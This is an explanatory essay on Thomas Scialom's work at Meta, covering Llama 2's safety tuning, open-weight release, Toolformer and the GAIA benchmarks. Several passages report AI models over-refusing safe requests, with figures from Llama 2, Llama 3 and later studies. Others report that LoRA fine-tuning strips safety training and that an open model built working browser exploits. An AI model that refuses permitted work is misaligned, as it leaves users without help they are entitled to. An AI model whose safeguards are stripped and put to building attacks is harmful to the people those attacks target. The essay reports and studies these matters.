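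The Llama 3 paper doesn't directly compare the model's false refusals with Llama 2's. On Meta's internal tests, which outsiders can't repeat, the largest Llama 3 model produced significantly fewer violations than a rival open model but more false refusals, so Meta was still leaning towards caution. Meta also moved some of the strictness from the model to Llama Guard, an optional filter that checks prompts and answers. In English, filtering both cut violations by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals. Developers could choose their own balance by turning the filter on for only some types of harm.

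Outside evidence also suggests that Meta loosened its models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals when a prompt told the model to answer as someone from a particular social group. Later Llama models had substantially fewer than earlier ones. Alibaba's Qwen models improved too, but Google's Gemma 2 refused much more than its predecessor, so newer models don't always refuse less. These prompts test only one source of false refusals, so the result doesn't show whether Llama also improved on questions about killing computer processes.

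More recent work suggests that the wording of safety examples matters as well as their number. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B their own safety training. When the examples contained only statements of refusal, the model answered 48% of safe XSTest questions after training on 256 examples, but 24% after training on 1,024. When the examples contained only the reasons why a request was harmful, it answered 71% at both sizes and complied with at most 6% of harmful requests. Some of Llama 2's false refusals may therefore have come from how its annotators phrased their safe answers, and the team might have avoided them without using less safety data.

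### The missing model

The team trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat but didn't release it with the others. *Llama 2* attributes this in a footnote to a lack of time for sufficient red teaming. Jon Krohn, the host of the Super Data Science Podcast, had noticed in one of the paper's charts that this model looked less safe than the other sizes and closer to other open models. Scialom confirmed that this was one of the main reasons for holding it back. He didn't know the cause, but suggested it might have been an error in the evaluation or a fault in the fine-tuning. The team released the other sizes instead of taking up to three more weeks to find out.

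The two accounts are compatible, since a worrying result is a good reason to want more red teaming, but a reader of the footnote alone would think the team had only run out of time. On an automatic test, the 34-billion-parameter model produced toxic text in 0.02% of cases, about the same as the other sizes, and it was the most truthful of the four. These results make an evaluation error plausible but don't settle the matter, because those tests weren't designed to provoke the model in the way the human evaluation was.

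The decision fits Scialom's preference for caution, but it also shows the limits of that caution. The team had trained all four sizes in much the same way, and it released three of them without knowing what had gone wrong with the fourth. Those three had done better than the fourth in separate human evaluations.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Scialom told the Super Data Science Podcast that an open model should meet a higher safety standard than a closed one because it is harder to control. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests and restrict access, he said, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model as they like. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) demonstrated that such retraining can remove the safeguards, so a higher standard at release doesn't make them last.

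Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal if someone removes its refusals. The Llama 2 team had done nearly the opposite with offensive text, leaving it in the pre-training data so that developers could use the model to detect hate speech. The team also found that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer safety examples afterwards.

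## What does he think about open release, agents and general AI?

Scialom knew that people could retrain an open model as they liked, and he still wanted Meta to publish the weights. He told the Super Data Science Podcast in 2023 that AI would be "nowhere without open sourcing", and gave BERT, the first GPT and the transformer (the network design behind almost all language models) as examples. By then the strongest models were available only through an API, where customers send requests to a model on the company's computers. He thought this held back academics who wanted to study the models and businesses that wanted to adapt them.

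He also expects outsiders to improve an open model quickly. Llama 2 could handle only text, up to about 4,000 tokens at a time. The team left these limits because it expected other people to overcome them, and he says they did within a week. In 2024 he hoped for something similar with the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose 405 billion parameters were far too many for a home computer. He told Latent Space that people had also called earlier Llamas too big, and that two weeks later one was running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

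His other reason for supporting open release is that he doesn't want a few people to control a very capable model, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn to do roughly any mental task a person can. But his support was conditional, and in 2023 he judged that language models were not yet dangerous enough to withhold. He praised OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their models closed, for setting a high standard of safety, and said Meta had learned from their work. He expected an open AGI to come eventually, along with regulation, and warned against rushing. He added that open had always been better than closed, "historically speaking".

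That history is mostly about ordinary software, whose makers can fix a flaw with an update. Nobody can recall or repair model weights once people have downloaded them, so a developer applying Scialom's test has to judge before release everything that people might later get the model to do.

A recent case shows how hard that is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model. The model used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The report appeared ten weeks after the model's release.

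Permanence also benefits laboratories that build on downloaded weights, because the supplier can't withdraw the model or change how it behaves. For Llama 2, which was poor at code, this benefit could reasonably outweigh the risk. Anyone arguing for the release of a model that can write attacks also has to show that defenders gain at least as much as attackers.

### How close are open models to closed ones?

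In July 2024 Scialom told Latent Space that Llama 3.1 405B had caught up with GPT-4 and was close to OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. He said the gap was "getting smaller and smaller". In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured such gaps by counting the days between each open release and the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on a fixed index.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
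|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The first figure fits Scialom's account, since OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days before Llama 3.1. But the gap did not keep shrinking. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

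Other estimates put open models further behind. Epoch AI found that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and compares the difference in ability to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, so the longer figure may better reflect how open models do on unfamiliar work.

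Researchers also often get open weights without enough information about the training data. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Röttger and colleagues had run into this problem when they tried to explain Llama 2's false refusals.

### Meta's changes of policy

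Meta itself became less committed to openness. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might release less. The company introduced a new model family, Muse, in April 2026.

By August the emphasis had changed again. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argued against leaving advanced AI to a few institutions and described "balance of power as the foundation of safety", which is close to Scialom's argument. On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a "permissive" licence, Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. Three weeks later Meta released the larger Muse Spark 1.3. It would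 not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model had extra safety post-training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that it met the company's thresholds for release. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks the open model is probably a retrained version of Muse Spark 1.2, which is older than 1.3. A few days earlier Meta had announced its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept them closed.

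The licence is also narrower than that of Llama 2, which was free for any company with fewer than 700 million active users. Lambert reports that a company using Muse Spark Open in its products needs a separate agreement if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs.

Holding back the newest models gives Meta time to find problems before publishing, which fits Scialom's advice not to rush. It fits his argument about power less well, because outsiders could download Meta's best model in 2024 and now get an older one. Meta has also lost its lead among open developers. Lambert places Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and by December Raschka considered Amazon's Ergo the leading American open model.

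### Toolformer

Scialom's work on agents, which are models that plan and act over several steps, grew out of an idea he had in mid-2022. Some systems already let a model search a collection of documents before it answered. He wanted to give a model several tools, such as a calculator and a search engine, and have it learn when to use each. Timo Schick led the project, described in *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), and Scialom was the paper's last author.

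The method needs only a few written examples for each tool. It searches ordinary text for places where a tool would have helped the model predict the next words. One of the paper's examples is a sentence about 1,400 participants, of whom 400 (or 29%) passed a test.

1. The model sees a few examples of calculator calls and suggests its own for this sentence. One suggestion is to insert Calculator(400 / 1400) just before "29%".
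2. The software runs the call and gets 0.29.
3. The model predicts the words after that point with the result in front of it, and again without it.
4. If the result makes those words sufficiently easier to predict, the call stays in the text. Otherwise the software deletes it.
5. The model trains on the text with the surviving calls included.

A call survives if

L(without) − L(with) ≥ τ,

where L is the loss, a weighted sum of −log p over the next few tokens, and p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. The first token has a weight of one third, and later ones count for less. L(without) is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with a call but no result, so the result itself has to help. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.02 without the calculator and 0.8 with it. The token's loss falls from 3.91 to 0.22. If nothing else changes, the weighted loss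 falls by 1.23, which is above the usual threshold of 1.

Scialom told the Super Data Science Podcast that the model learns when a tool "increases the perplexity". This was a slip, because perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a text, and a useful tool lowers it. For a single token, perplexity is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so raising p from 0.02 to 0.8 lowers perplexity from 50 to 1.25.

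Schick and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, it solved 7.5% before the training and 40.4% afterwards. GPT-3, about 25 times as large, solved 14.0%. When the researchers stopped the trained model from calling tools, it solved 14.8%, so most of the gain came from the calculator. But the model couldn't use one tool's result as the input for another. The method also found only a few thousand useful calculator calls in more than a million documents.

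About a month after Toolformer came out, OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT and cited the paper. Scialom says that other people were thinking about the idea at the time and that OpenAI's method was quite different, and he doesn't claim that OpenAI copied Toolformer. He concluded that tool use needed a stronger model that could follow instructions, so he left the project to work on Llama 2.

*Llama 2* supports that decision. The team never trained the chat model to use tools. In one example, a user describes a search function and a calculator and asks how to find the difference in age between LeBron James and the US president. The model proposes searching for each age and then subtracting, the kind of chain Toolformer couldn't manage. With a calculator, Llama 2-Chat solved 67.1% of the ASDiv problems. It was a much stronger model than Toolformer to start with, so comparing their results isn't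 a fair test of the two methods, but the score shows how much a better model could do without special training. Scialom now calls Toolformer's method obsolete.

### The risks of models that act

Scialom was also last author of *Augmented Language Models*, a 2023 survey by Mialon, Dessì and colleagues. They warned that an answer based on a tool may look more trustworthy than it is. They also distinguished tools that only bring information to the model from tools that let it change something in the world without a person's approval. For example, a model that can buy train tickets could spend a traveller's money on the wrong train, as well as give misleading train times.

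Scialom told the podcast that tools raise the risks by another order of magnitude compared with a chat window. His 2023 defence of open release is therefore harder to apply to Muse Spark Open, because he was defending the release of a chat model and Meta built Muse Spark Open for coding and work as an agent. The developer of an open agent can't require a person to approve its actions, because whoever runs it can remove that step.

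### GAIA and Gaia2

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), with Scialom again as last author, wrote *GAIA* to measure progress towards useful assistants. It has 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps to answer. One asks for the actual enrolment in a clinical trial of *H. pylori* in acne patients from January to May 2018, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. A person has to find the right trial and read off the number, which is 90. Every answer is a word, a number or a short list, so a program can mark it. The researchers published the answers to 166 questions and withheld the answers to the other 300.

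People answered 92% correctly, taking about 7 minutes per question on the easiest level and 18 on the hardest. GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, even though the researchers had picked suitable plugins by hand. On the easiest level, GPT-4 alone scored 9.1%. Scialom remembered this as zero or 5% when he spoke to Latent Space, but his point holds. By July 2024, agents that prompted a model to plan, act and check its progress had reached 60% on that level, which he called "kind of a breakthrough".

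Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI reported 67% across all levels for its Deep Research agent in February 2025. That autumn, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 75% on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Princeton tested only the questions with published answers. Those answers had been online for nearly two years, so some may have been in the model's training data.

GAIA's questions also leave out much of what makes an assistant's work difficult, because nothing changes while the agent is thinking. Froger and colleagues designed Gaia2 to fix this. Its 1,120 tasks take place on a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and other apps, and time passes while the agent works. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who is ordering a cab and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. In another, it arranges to view a property with a friend, who may suggest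 a different property. Some requests are ambiguous or impossible, and the agent should ask the user instead of guessing. A checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with the actions the task required.

The best model in the launch tests, GPT-5 set to reason at length, completed 42% of the tasks. Kimi K2, the best open model, completed 21%. GPT-5 failed almost all the tasks with deadlines because it was still reasoning when time ran out, and it did much better when the simulation didn't count its reasoning time. These models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. But the result shows that longer reasoning, which helps on tests like GAIA, can make an assistant worse at tasks with deadlines.

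### From sceptic to cautious believer

The host of the Super Data Science Podcast reminded Scialom that in 2018 he had told French children that general intelligence was a fantasy and nowhere near. By 2023 he was undecided about whether scaling, or training larger models on more data, would be enough to reach it, though he leaned towards thinking it might be. He said his answer depended on his mood and that he had been late to see how far scaling could go.

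One reason was *Emergent World Representations* by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023). They trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They trained a second network to work out the state of each square from the first model's internal activity, with an error rate of only about 1.7%. When they changed that activity to flip a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Scialom took this as a clear signal that a model can learn more than which words or moves tend to follow each other. The experiment supports that, but Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so it provides little evidence about whether scaling alone would produce general intelligence.

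In July 2024 he told Latent Space that he would not bet against scaling. He also hoped for "some order of magnitude" more from connecting models into agents that could plan, backtrack, browse the web and run code. He considered existing agents "quite suboptimal" because they depended on prompts to make them plan. He wanted training to teach models to think before answering, ideally without writing out every step. Two months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, though still in words.

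Agents have since improved by more than he hoped, at least in the length of the work they can do. Mozilla's report gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. This is 40 times as long as people needed for the hardest GAIA questions, although the time-horizon tasks are mostly about software and the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Open models reach the same level about four months later. Meta says Muse Spark Open, running on desktop computers, has fixed bugs and added features in a real iPhone app and operated a video editor from start to finish.

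Reliability has improved less clearly. Scialom remarked in 2023 that people can get every question right on a very simple task, while a model that has just done something impressive will fail at something silly. A 50% horizon is compatible with such failures, because an agent at that limit fails half of its tasks and the user has to check which ones.
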